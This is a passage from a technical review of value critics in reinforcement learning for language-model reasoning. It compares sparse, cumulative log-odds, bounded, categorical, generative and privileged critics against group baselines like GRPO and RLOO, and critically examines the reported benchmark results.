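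The choice of positions made a large difference in the 4-billion-parameter runs:

| Where the value loss applies | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Every token (PPO) | 37.60 |
| Three random positions | 36.59 |
| 20, 50 and 80 per cent | 44.65 |
| 30, 60 and 90 per cent, without the late position | 44.10 |
| 30, 60 and 90 per cent, with the late position | 45.57 |

The late position also cut the rate of repetitive output from 18.33 to 1.12 per cent. In a separate comparison of training rewards, using three, four or eight positions earned higher rewards than PPO, while using 16 or 64 did little better than PPO. Rewards varied noticeably between runs, but the drop from eight to 16 positions was substantial.

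These results support sparse training more clearly than they support either explanation for it. Training on three random positions limits the variance penalty to three predictions, just as training on three fixed positions does. The random positions are also at least 1 per cent of the response apart 94 per cent of the time. If the two proposed causes were the whole explanation, random positions should have helped. Sixteen evenly spaced positions in an 8,192-token response are about 500 tokens apart, so redundancy explains their poor result only if gradients remain similar over that distance. Part of the benefit may come from reliably covering the end of each response.

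Choosing training positions at fixed percentages of the response also introduces a bias. Token 900 receives a value target only if the response ends up about 1,000, 1,500 or 3,000 tokens long, and the final length isn't yet available to the critic. If success depends on length, the average target at that prefix differs from the prefix's true value. In practice the benefits apparently outweighed this bias. SP3O reduced the squared error in the shape of the value curve by 36, 11 and 21 per cent at 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the response, respectively. SP3O trains on these positions, so the improvement elsewhere may be smaller.

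### Adding up changes in log-odds

Wang and colleagues change the form of the critic instead. With a 0/1 reward, the value is the probability of success, and each new token is evidence about whether the response will succeed. For a fixed policy, Bayes' rule gives

$$V(s_{t+1}) = V(s_t)\,\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad 1-V(s_{t+1}) = \big(1-V(s_t)\big)\,\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}{P(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

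Dividing one equation by the other cancels $P(a_t \mid s_t)$. Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} + \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

$\log\frac{V}{1-V}$ is the log-odds of success. Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.8, or odds of 4:1, and the next token appears in 1 per cent of successful continuations but 16 per cent of failed ones. The odds then fall by a factor of 16 to 1:4, and the value becomes 0.2. The identity holds only for values strictly between 0 and 1, because the log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1.

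*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had used the same identity five months earlier without training a critic. It estimates the last term from the ratio between a token's probability when the prompt includes the correct answer and its probability when it doesn't. If these ratios were exact, the token credits in a response would add up to $R - V(s_1)$, but with the estimated ratios, the average gap between the sum and this value grew with response length.

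TPPO trains a critic to output a number $f(s_i)$ at each position, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

$$\hat v_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\Big)$$

It uses the cross-entropy loss, $-R\log \hat v_t - (1-R)\log(1-\hat v_t)$, averaged over the response. Like squared error, this loss has its expected minimum at the true probability of success. Each output affects every later prediction, so its gradient collects all the later errors:

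$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(s_i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}(\hat v_t-R)$$

For predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7 in a successful response, the gradients are −0.475, −0.35, −0.25 and −0.075. They all have the same sign, so a single response still can't show which steps helped and which hurt.

A standard critic with a sigmoid output can represent the same values, but the two critics differ in how easily they learn some of them. After a fatal mistake, a standard critic must output a low value at every later token, while the cumulative critic needs one large negative output followed by outputs near zero.

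Excluding the first, the critic outputs that Wang and colleagues report average −0.0005, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Halving the odds of success over a 50-token sentence would take an output of about −0.014 at every token, more than six standard deviations from that average. Unless a few rare outputs are much larger, the critic's estimates must change gradually over long stretches of text.

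The policies still improved considerably. With eight responses per prompt, TPPO's average score on seven mathematics tests was 7.0 points higher than PPO's for Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 points higher for Qwen3-8B-Base. With one response per prompt, the gain for Qwen3-8B-Base was 7.5 points. On Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, from a different model family, TPPO beat PPO by 3.6 points but GRPO by only 0.9.

### Whether better direction explains the gains

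To isolate the critic's form, Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained three critics on it:

| Critic and loss | Direction correct, all non-zero changes | Direction correct, changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.51% | 51.19% |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.70% | 51.14% |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.71% | 53.94% |

TPPO's critic improves on the standard cross-entropy critic by 2.0 points, or 2.8 with the noisiest changes removed, but it still gets the direction wrong almost half the time. During joint training, its lead over PPO reached 3.9 to 6.8 points at the last four checkpoints, partly because PPO's accuracy fell.

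Wang and colleagues also report a much larger gain in the accuracy of the advantages' signs, 15 to 20 points at those checkpoints. We can learn very little about the critic from this gain. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $R - \hat v_t$, and a sigmoid keeps $\hat v_t$ between 0 and 1, so TPPO's advantages are positive in every successful response and negative in every failed one, whatever the critic has learned. The reference advantages, which use Monte Carlo values, have the same signs except where every continuation ends like the original response, in which case they are zero. TPPO's score is therefore the share of test points where at least one continuation ends differently.

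That share depends on the policy, and the two methods were tested on responses from their own policies. A rough measure of how undecided those responses are is the share of intervals in which the Monte Carlo value changes at all. TPPO's lead on this measure almost matches its lead in advantage signs:

| Policy updates | TPPO's lead in advantage signs, points | TPPO's lead in intervals with any value change, points |
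|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 19.4 | 19.0 |

A two-point gain in how often the critic gets the direction right probably isn't enough to explain the policy results, although small improvements could build up over hundreds of updates. TPPO's values were also closer to the Monte Carlo values at every position tested on AIME responses. At $\lambda = 1$, this accuracy reduces noise even if the critic often gets the direction wrong.

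The loss matters too. A standard critic trained with cross-entropy beat ordinary PPO but not TPPO. The cumulative critic trained with squared error deteriorated early and finished well below the other versions. Wang and colleagues credit the cumulative form with most of the gain, but this result shows that that gain depends on cross-entropy. One likely reason is that squared error through a sigmoid gives almost no gradient when a prediction is confidently wrong.

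A weak baseline may account for some of the rest. Plain PPO with Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 37.5 in Wang and colleagues' experiments but 48.50 in the SP3O experiments, on nearly the same seven tests. TPPO averaged 45.9, which is below the SP3O experiments' PPO result. The training problems differed, so this doesn't show that TPPO is worse than well-tuned PPO. But the two PPO baselines differ by more than TPPO's gain, and part of that gain could come from stabilising a poor run.

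### What a flat critic costs

At $\lambda = 1$, a flat critic adds noise to the policy gradient but doesn't bias it in expectation. For example, the true value after the false claim about $x = 0$ is at most 0.008. If a flat critic predicts 0.5 for the tokens there, their average squared advantage is 0.25, compared with about 0.008 for an exact critic. Those tokens add roughly 30 times as much noise, though their unwanted updates cancel over enough responses. The cancellation is exact only for the first update on a batch. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* notes that errors in the advantages affect which tokens PPO clips, so they can change later updates.

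When $\lambda$ is below 1, changes in the critic's value estimates become part of the training signal. If PPO treated the false claim as a single step at $\lambda = 0$, the claim would get an advantage of +0.036 instead of −0.992, and collecting more data wouldn't correct the sign. If the critic's estimates are perfectly flat, the only signal comes from the last token, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ it fades before it reaches the early tokens of a long response.

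A critic that can't judge small steps may still be able to judge long ones. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs of up to 50,000 tokens. The policy writes 16 continuations of the same unfinished proof, each 10,000 tokens long. The critic scores the proof so far at the end of each continuation, and the advantage is that score minus the group's average. This is $\lambda = 0$ with a 10,000-token chunk as the action, so the update doesn't need a finished proof. Wen and colleagues use this method only on problems where the critic's recent error has been small. The share of sampled problems that qualified rose to about 70 per cent by step 200. Even on these, they finish the proofs a quarter of the time to check the critic.

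The method reached a best score of 20.57 per cent, compared with 18.50 for GRPO. With 2,000-token chunks, it kept pace for 50 steps, peaked at 16.62, and fell to 13.57 by step 120. When Wen and colleagues trusted the critic on every problem as soon as its average error was low, learning stalled and scores declined.

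## Changing what the critic predicts and what it sees

An ordinary critic makes a single pass over the text that the policy has read and outputs one unrestricted number per prefix. Because the policy update uses only this number and developers discard the critic after training, they can restrict its output, let it reason before answering, or show it information that the policy will never have.

### Keeping values inside the reward range

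If every reward is 0 or 1, the true value of every prefix lies between 0 and 1, but a linear value head can still output 3 or −40. Qi and colleagues bounded the value head's output in Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), a recipe they built by changing PPO one step at a time. They tested each step on 1,460 solvable problems, where a sound recipe should reach almost full reward. Fitting so few problems can harm performance on new ones, so they also tracked accuracy on the 2025 AIME.

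| Step | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limit the change in each token's probability instead of the ratio | Reward no longer collapsed at λ = 1 |
| 2 | Bound values to the reward range | Training became stable at λ = 0.99 |
| 3 | Train the critic on observed outcomes | Reward rose faster and more steadily |
| 4 | Stop normalising advantages | Similar training reward, better AIME accuracy |
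| 5 | Show the critic the reference answer | Faster training, but an earlier peak on AIME |
| 6 | Set the policy's λ from response length, with α = 0.4 | Faster than λ = 1, with less overfitting than a fixed 0.99 |

After step 1 they lowered λ to 0.99 so that any weakness in the recipe would show up sooner. Each step kept the earlier changes, except that step 6 left out the reference answer.

Step 1 replaces PPO's objective with that of divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO). With its usual ratio limit of 0.2, PPO stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has risen from 0.01 to 0.012, or from 0.8 to 0.96. DPPO instead limits the absolute change in probability, and the limit is the same for both tokens.

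Step 2 passes the head's raw output $z$ through an arctangent:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\Big(\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan z\Big)$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the arctangent maps raw outputs of 0, 1 and 10 to values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.97. TPPO's sigmoid also keeps values in range, but the arctangent flattens out much more slowly. At a raw output of 10, its slope is about 70 times the sigmoid's, so training with squared error can still correct a wrong prediction near 0 or 1. But the raw output must reach about 32 to give a value of 0.99. Qi and colleagues compared the arctangent only with a linear head, so a sigmoid might do just as well.

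Bounding the values limits the size of the critic's errors but doesn't remove the bias they cause when $\lambda$ is below 1. In the earlier algebra example, the critic's values of 0.3 and 0.7 were both within range, and training still favoured the worse opening. The method also needs a known reward range. A KL penalty inside the reward would push some returns below 0, so the range would have to extend below 0 too.

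The case for removing normalisation (step 4) is clearest late in training. Suppose the policy succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the critic correctly predicts 0.99. Successes then get an advantage of +0.01 and failures get −0.99, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Normalisation multiplies every advantage by about ten, even though the policy has little left to learn. Qi and colleagues argue that the update should shrink at this point. That can't fully explain the benefit of removing normalisation if the optimiser is AdamW, which largely ignores the overall size of the gradient and would undo much of the shrinkage. In a later test on a larger dataset, removing normalisation brought only a modest gain, which they attribute to training not having converged.

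### BPCO against a group baseline

Qi and colleagues then compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO sampled 16 responses per prompt and BPCO sampled one. Both used DPPO's policy objective.

| Policy | Training task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,300 mathematics problems | BPCO ahead |
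| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | About 17,000 mathematics problems | About equal |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | The same problems | BPCO ahead |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Open-ended prompts, scored by a judge using a rubric | BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up |

The two larger models have 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token.

BPCO also beat an older critic recipe in every setting. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the older recipe's AIME accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 steps. Both recipes use observed-outcome targets and a length-adaptive $\lambda$. The only differences are that BPCO has a bounded head instead of a linear one and uses raw instead of normalised advantages, so the results are good evidence that these two changes help when combined. The bounded head probably matters more, since removing the bound from the 1.5-billion-parameter run slowed learning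 and lowered AIME accuracy.

The comparison with Dr. GRPO is harder to interpret. Both methods used the same number of responses per iteration, but Dr. GRPO trained on only a sixteenth as many prompts, so BPCO may have benefited from the greater variety. BPCO also needs more computation per response. A critic as large as the policy raises the arithmetic from about 10 operations per parameter per token to 18, so Dr. GRPO could have processed 1.8 times as many responses with the same computation. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out the critic's computation and memory.

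### Predicting a distribution instead of a number

A categorical critic divides the range of possible values into bins. Its head gives each bin a score, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The value is the average of the bin centres $z_i$, weighted by these probabilities:

$$V = \sum_i p_i z_i$$

The policy update uses only this average. The critic, however, trains by cross-entropy, $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$, against a target distribution $q$ that the code builds from the ordinary value target. For a target of 0.65 and bins 0.2 wide, three common constructions give:

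| Bin centre | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

One-hot rounds the target to 0.6. Two-hot splits the probability between the two nearest centres so that the average stays at 0.65. HL-Gauss centres a normal curve on the target and gives each bin the area under the curve within its edges:

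$$q_i \propto \Phi\Big(\frac{z_i+\Delta/2-y}{\sigma}\Big)-\Phi\Big(\frac{z_i-\Delta/2-y}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the target, $\Delta$ is the bin width, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\sigma$ is 0.15, three-quarters of the bin width. The lower edge of the 0.6 bin is 1 standard deviation below the target and the upper edge is a third of a standard deviation above it, so the bin's share is 0.63 − 0.16 = 0.47. The critic therefore gets some credit for probability it places in nearby bins.

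Imani and White introduced HL-Gauss for ordinary regression in 2018. In *Stop Regressing* (2024), Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues applied it to value functions in reinforcement learning. HL-Gauss improved performance over squared error by about 30 per cent on single Atari games with mixture-of-experts networks, 40 per cent on the word game Wordle and 67 per cent on robotic manipulation. They attribute the gains mainly to better handling of noisy and shifting targets. Many of those targets were bootstrapped, so they shifted whenever the network's predictions did. A language-model critic trained at $\lambda = 1$ also has noisy targets, but they aren't bootstrapped, so the Atari results may not carry over.

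### Results with categorical critics

*Start Classifying* tested HL-Gauss on language models, using 101 bins from −0.1 to 1.1. The margins beyond 0 and 1 leave room for the normal curve on both sides of each reward. The main runs trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at $\lambda = 1$ with rewards of 0 and 1. The scores are averages over five sets of competition problems:

| Critic | Accuracy | At least one success in 256 attempts |
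|---|---|---|
| Linear head, squared error (PPO) | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| Two bins, success or failure | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| 101 bins, one-hot | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| 101 bins, two-hot | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| 101 bins, HL-Gauss | 18.74 | 48.06 |
| No critic (DAPO) | 16.00 | 42.34 |

HL-Gauss also beat PPO by 1.9 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, 1.7 on mathematics with a code tool and 2.2 on Search-R1. The larger head adds about 0.006 per cent to the model's parameters and does not noticeably affect training time.

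It is less clear why HL-Gauss helped. In the main runs, the value target was always 0 or 1. If a prefix has a 70 per cent chance of success, the best HL-Gauss prediction puts 70 per cent of its probability in a hump around 1 and 30 per cent in a hump around 0, which averages to 0.7. Squared error and the two-bin loss are also minimised by predicting 0.7. The benefit must therefore come from how the critic learns, and the paper presents the method as an aid to optimisation.

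Some of the ranking is probably chance. With the paper's bin positions, the one-hot and two-hot targets are almost the same. For a reward of 1, one-hot puts all the probability in one bin, while two-hot puts 92 per cent there and 8 per cent in the next bin. Their accuracies still differ by 2.7 points, which is nearly the gap between HL-Gauss and PPO. Widening $\sigma$ from 0.009 to 0.012 also lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Even at 0.012 the two humps are more than 80 standard deviations apart, which counts against the paper's suggestion that wide smoothing blurs fine distinctions between values. The repeated gains over PPO across models and tasks are stronger evidence for HL-Gauss than the ranking in this table.

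The paper also compared the critics' predictions with the outcomes of 256 continuations from each of 7,680 prefixes of AIME solutions. HL-Gauss's Brier score, which is the mean squared error of predicted probabilities, was 19 per cent lower than the squared-error critic's. The gap was largest on prefixes that usually fail, which the squared-error critic tended to overrate. PPO's advantages with that critic therefore averaged −0.60 on failed responses and +0.23 on successful ones, compared with −0.47 and +0.46 with HL-Gauss.

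An accurate critic shouldn't always produce this symmetry, though *Start Classifying* treats it as a sign of a better learning signal. If the critic is right on average and a share $p$ of responses succeed, the advantages average zero overall, so the average for failures must be $p/(1-p)$ times the average for successes in magnitude. At a success rate of one third, the average for failures should be half as large. The Brier scores are better evidence that HL-Gauss improved the critic.

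Zhou and colleagues got less encouraging results when they used an HL-Gauss critic as a comparison for EasyPPO. On the FrontierCS programming problems, the policy collapsed. On Search-R1, it improved and then lost much of its gain, especially on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, two of the seven question sets. Explained variance was of little use as a warning. On FrontierCS, it approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed, perhaps because the broken policy's scores were easy to predict. On Search-R1, it stayed positive throughout the decline. Plain PPO also collapsed on both tasks, so HL-Gauss may just have failed to fix a problem that PPO already had. The HL-Gauss critic's best Search-R1 score was higher than plain PPO's.

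### Critics that reason before giving a value

Judging an unfinished proof can take several steps of reasoning, but an ordinary critic has only one pass through a fixed number of layers. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this limits what it can represent. They use a result from complexity theory about tasks constructed so that computing their exact values requires a long sequence of dependent calculations. Under a widely believed conjecture, a transformer of fixed depth can't compute these values in one pass, however wide it is. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit if the text can be long enough. Because the tasks are specially constructed, the result doesn't prove that the same limit applies to valuing a half-finished algebra solution.

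The Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC) method keeps the critic's vocabulary layer and drops the value head. The critic reads the problem and partial solution, writes an analysis, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the code divides by 10. The critic does this once per segment of the response, about every 120 tokens.

The critic first learns the format from analyses written by GPT-5. It then trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(R-\hat v)^2$, where $\hat v$ is its prediction and $R$ is the outcome, so maximising the reward minimises squared error. The prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because the value depends on which policy will finish the solution. GPT-5 itself predicted poorly, with a mean squared error of 0.129 with this information and 0.164 without it. The trained 8-billion-parameter critic had errors of 0.051 and 0.058.

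Shan and colleagues froze an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its responses, using ten random seeds for each setup. They tested the critics on 14,190 prefixes, with 16 continuations of each as the reference. Ordinary critics had similar errors at every size, and their results varied sharply between seeds. Generative critics had lower errors at every size, improved consistently with size and varied much less between seeds.

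Shan and colleagues found that ordinary critics didn't improve with size, which seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that larger critics produced better policies. Tuning may explain part of the difference. Shan and colleagues tried learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ and selected the lowest for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter ordinary critics. An even lower rate might have worked better, so the experiment doesn't prove that ordinary critics can't improve with size.

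The generative critic was also better at choosing the best of several next segments, which is closer to what credit assignment needs:

| Candidates | Random choice | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Its advantage over the ordinary critic grew on unfamiliar problems. Its squared error was 20 per cent lower on held-out problems like those in training, 52 per cent lower on AIME problems and 49 per cent lower on the science questions in GPQA. This could matter during a long run, as the policy starts to write solutions unlike those the critic first trained on.

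The better critic improved the policy modestly. After 200 steps, GenAC averaged 51.90 per cent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.39 for VC-PPO and 50.22 for GRPO. Two more VC-PPO runs scored 51.23 and 50.93, so GenAC's single run was only 0.7 points above the best of the three. The gap was still widening late in training, so a longer run might have made the difference clearer.

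GenAC needs much more inference. A 2,048-token response has about 17 segments, and the critic generates around 300 tokens on each, for a total of roughly 5,100 tokens, or 2.5 times the length of the response. Shan and colleagues estimate that an iteration takes 2.1 times as much arithmetic as PPO. Over the whole run, including the critic's initial training, GenAC takes about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as GRPO. Training time could increase by more than the arithmetic does, because a GPU generates text one token at a time but can process a finished response in parallel.

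Judging fewer points would reduce the computation. For a 4,000-token response, Shan and colleagues calculate that going from 33 judgements to 5 would cut the arithmetic per iteration from 3.8 times GRPO's to 2.1 times, only slightly more than PPO's. They haven't tested how much accuracy this would lose.

### Giving the critic information the policy lacks

A less compute-intensive way to make the critic's task easier is to give it information that the policy doesn't have. A privileged value function takes the usual prefix plus this extra information $z$, such as a reference solution. Robotics researchers gave the critic a simulator's full state as early as 2017, while the policy worked from images.

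The extra information leaves the average policy gradient unchanged if, given the prefix, $z$ is independent of the token about to come. The expectation then splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \mid s_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t,z) \mid s_t\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \mid s_t\big] = 0$$

The second factor is zero for the same reason as with an ordinary baseline.

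The response's own later tokens fail this condition because they depend on the current one. Take the earlier choice between "factor" and "expand", with success rates of 60 and 40 per cent, and suppose the policy chooses each half the time. With $\lambda = 1$ and well-trained critics, the average advantages are:

| What the critic sees | Prediction for "factor" | Prediction for "expand" | Average advantage of "factor" | Average advantage of "expand" |
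|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt and a reference answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| The same, plus the opening word | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus the rest of the response | The actual outcome | The actual outcome | 0 | 0 |

The second row has the same effect as reading values one position late, so the policy gets no credit for choosing "factor". In the third, every advantage is exactly zero, so the policy learns nothing. Any token also gets no credit if the critic can see what the policy wrote next. This bug looks like a success when measured by explained variance, which rises to 1 as the critic learns to read off the outcome.

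For the same reason, *Le Critique* rules out the response's own reward and any verifier feedback on that response. It allows other responses to the same prompt, along with their rewards, because the policy samples them independently.

A reference answer and these sibling responses help only because real critics are imperfect. They don't change the exact value of a prefix, since the prompt already determines the correct answer and the siblings don't affect how the policy will finish this response. In Sudoku, for instance, a critic that sees the solution can compare a partly filled grid with it instead of having to solve much of the puzzle to tell whether the grid is right.

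Another way to use privileged information is self-distillation, which trains the policy to imitate a copy of itself that is given this information. That changes the training objective and may teach the policy reasoning that it can't reproduce without the information. A privileged critic at $\lambda = 1$ doesn't change the objective, but unlike self-distillation, it can't learn from a critique of the finished response.

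### Experiments with privileged critics

*Le Critique* trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles; CodeIO, in which the model predicts a program's output or finds an input that produces a given output; and Sudoku, in which the model fills in one cell per turn. All the critics used $\lambda = 1$, so privileged information could help the policy only by reducing noise.

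| Task | Responses per prompt | Extra information | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 1 | Reference answer | The ordinary critic levelled off earlier than the privileged one |
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | Reference answer | Both critics beat the group average; the privileged one was slightly better |
| CodeIO | 4 | The other three responses and their rewards | The ordinary critic fell slightly below the group average; the privileged one beat both |
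| Sudoku | 4 | The solved grid | The privileged critic was best, with its largest gain over the ordinary one |

The averages cover two seeds for Reasoning Gym and three for the other tasks. The privileged critic also had higher explained variance in every case. The increase was largest in Sudoku and smallest in Reasoning Gym with eight responses, as with reward. The CodeIO result may be the most useful because group sampling already produces the extra information the critic sees, and no reference answer is needed.

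Each critic run used two more eight-GPU machines than the group-average run, one to train the critic and one to serve its predictions. This raised the total from two machines to four for Reasoning Gym and from four to six for Sudoku. The ordinary and privileged critics used identical hardware, so the comparison between them is fair. The critic and group-average runs were matched on the number of responses but not on computation.

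These scores are rewards on the training tasks, so they don't show whether the policy improved on new problems. The BPCO experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest that gains in training reward might not carry over to new problems when training data is scarce. On the 1,460-problem set, giving the critic the reference answers made training reward rise faster. AIME accuracy also rose faster at first, but it started to fall earlier, and the policy may have run out of useful problems sooner. On the set of 40,300 problems, the answers improved training speed and AIME accuracy. Official solutions helped modestly, although they were available for only 7,300 of the problems.

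On the rubric task, Qi and colleagues gave the critic the same rubric that the judge used. Explained variance rose, but the policy did no better than with ordinary BPCO, possibly because the task was simple enough that the critic did not need the rubric.

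## Deciding whether to train a critic

A developer can get a baseline without a critic by sampling several responses to the same prompt and averaging their rewards. Two such methods spread in 2024. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues applied to language models in *Back to Basics*, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. GRPO, from DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath*, compares it with the average of the whole group.

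### How a group baseline works

Suppose a policy writes four responses to one problem and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1:

| Response | Reward | GRPO baseline | GRPO advantage | RLOO baseline | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | +1/2 | 1/3 | +2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | +1/2 | 1/3 | +2/3 |

GRPO gives every token in a response that response's advantage. If the first response has 1,000 tokens, each gets +1/2, including those in any wrong step that the policy later corrected. Over many samples, the wrong step still gets a lower average advantage than its alternatives, because responses that contain it fail more often. The shared advantage therefore adds noise to the gradient but doesn't bias it.

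RLOO's baseline is valid because the other responses don't depend on this one's tokens. GRPO's average includes the response's own reward, which breaks the rule for baselines, but *Le Critique* shows that this only changes the scale. If $b_i$ is RLOO's baseline for response $i$ in a group of $K$, the group average is $\bar R = (R_i + (K-1)b_i)/K$, so

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{K-1}{K}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

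The factor is 3/4 in the example and 7/8 for eight responses. When every group has the same size, the factor shrinks the whole gradient equally.

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of eight responses succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the advantages. If only one succeeds, it is 0.33, and the division triples them. Prompts whose responses mostly get the same reward therefore get extra weight, which is why Dr. GRPO drops the division.

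If all the responses to a prompt score alike, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. With $K$ responses and a success rate of $p$, this happens with probability $p^K + (1-p)^K$. For groups of eight, that is about 1 per cent at a success rate of 50 per cent, 43 per cent at 90 and 92 per cent at 99. DAPO discards these groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Bai and colleagues note that groups on software-repair tasks often score alike, and that DAPO's resampling can require several times as many rollouts. A critic can't provide a learning signal on a prompt that the policy never solves, since the correct advantage there is also zero, but finding that out takes one response instead of eight.

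The group average is already a good estimate of a prompt's difficulty. *Le Critique* gives the variance of the RLOO baseline as $p(1-p)/(K-1)$, which at $p = 0.5$ means a standard error of 0.19 with eight responses and 0.13 with sixteen. Adding the variance of the outcome itself gives the variance of the advantage:

$$p(1-p) + \frac{p(1-p)}{K-1} = p(1-p)\,\frac{K}{K-1}$$

Knowing the prompt's success rate exactly would reduce this by only a fraction $1/K$, to $p(1-p)$. So when groups of eight are feasible, a critic that has learned only prompt difficulty can remove at most an eighth of the noise. To justify the memory it uses, a critic must either track how the chance of success changes within a response, which critics did poorly in the Monte Carlo tests, or make the groups unnecessary.

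### Why critics fell out of favour and came back

Dropping the critic removed a network and many settings: the critic's learning rate, starting weights, warm-up, loss and both values of $\lambda$. A badly fitted critic was also often worse than a group average. The paper on DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 reasoning model that made critic-free training popular, compared the two approaches, but *Le Critique* points out that it tested PPO only at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 1. That leaves out the values just below 1, where some later work got its best results.

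During 2025 several teams showed that PPO could handle long reasoning after all. VC-PPO and *VAPO* did so by repairing the critic. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made almost no repairs, using plain PPO with $\lambda = 1$, a rule-based reward and no KL penalty. Its model, trained from Qwen2.5-32B, slightly outscored the one DeepSeek had trained from the same base with GRPO on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, in about a tenth as many training steps. This result shows that plain PPO can compete with GRPO, but the two teams used different data and code, so it doesn't show that the critic caused the improvement.

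In 2026, the stronger reason to train a critic came from work on agents. An agent's attempt at a task can last two minutes or an hour, and a system that waits for every attempt leaves most of its GPUs idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by updating the policy while other attempts are still in progress. But a group method can't use any attempt until the slowest one in its group finishes. If 5 per cent of attempts are very slow, 34 per cent of groups of eight contain at least one. Training continues to update the policy while the finished attempts in those groups wait, so they come from an outdated policy by the time they are used.

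Bai and colleagues measured this delay, counted in policy versions. GRPO had the longest delay, and in their own method the delay fell sharply when it switched from groups to the critic.

Some settings rule out groups altogether. A live user, for instance, usually reacts to one answer, not eight.

### SAO

Hou and colleagues built single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO) for this situation. SAO, the method used in GLM-5.2's agent training, trains on each prompt's single response as soon as that response finishes.

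Several versions of the policy may have generated parts of the same response, so SAO stores each token's probability when the token is sampled and later compares it with the probability under the current policy. If the ratio falls outside a fixed range (0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs), the token contributes no gradient.

The critic takes two updates for every policy update. Its attention layers stay frozen because Hou and colleagues traced most of the critic's unstable gradients to those layers. The GAE calculation skips text returned by a tool and links the last token before it directly to the first token the model writes afterwards.

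Hou and colleagues tested SAO on Qwen3-30B-A3B with a Python tool. SAO scored 97.3 per cent on AIME 2025 against 84.2 for GRPO, but GRPO's training collapsed at about step 160. Adding SAO's masking stabilised GRPO and raised its score to 93.5, so most of the gap was not due to the critic. SAO still led by 3.8 points on AIME 2025 and by 4.0 to 4.3 on three other mathematics tests, but this lead appeared only after about 400 steps.

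| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| All the critic's weights trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| No critic; average of the prompt's last eight rewards | 79.8 | 55.3 |
| GRPO with the same masking | 93.5 | 70.8 |

With only one critic update, SAO is 1.5 points ahead of GRPO on AIME and 1 point behind on BeyondAIME, so its advantage depends heavily on how well the critic is trained. Freezing attention made a large difference on one test and almost none on the other, which suggests the results are quite noisy. The running average of a prompt's rewards did badly, probably because the earlier rewards came from much weaker policies.

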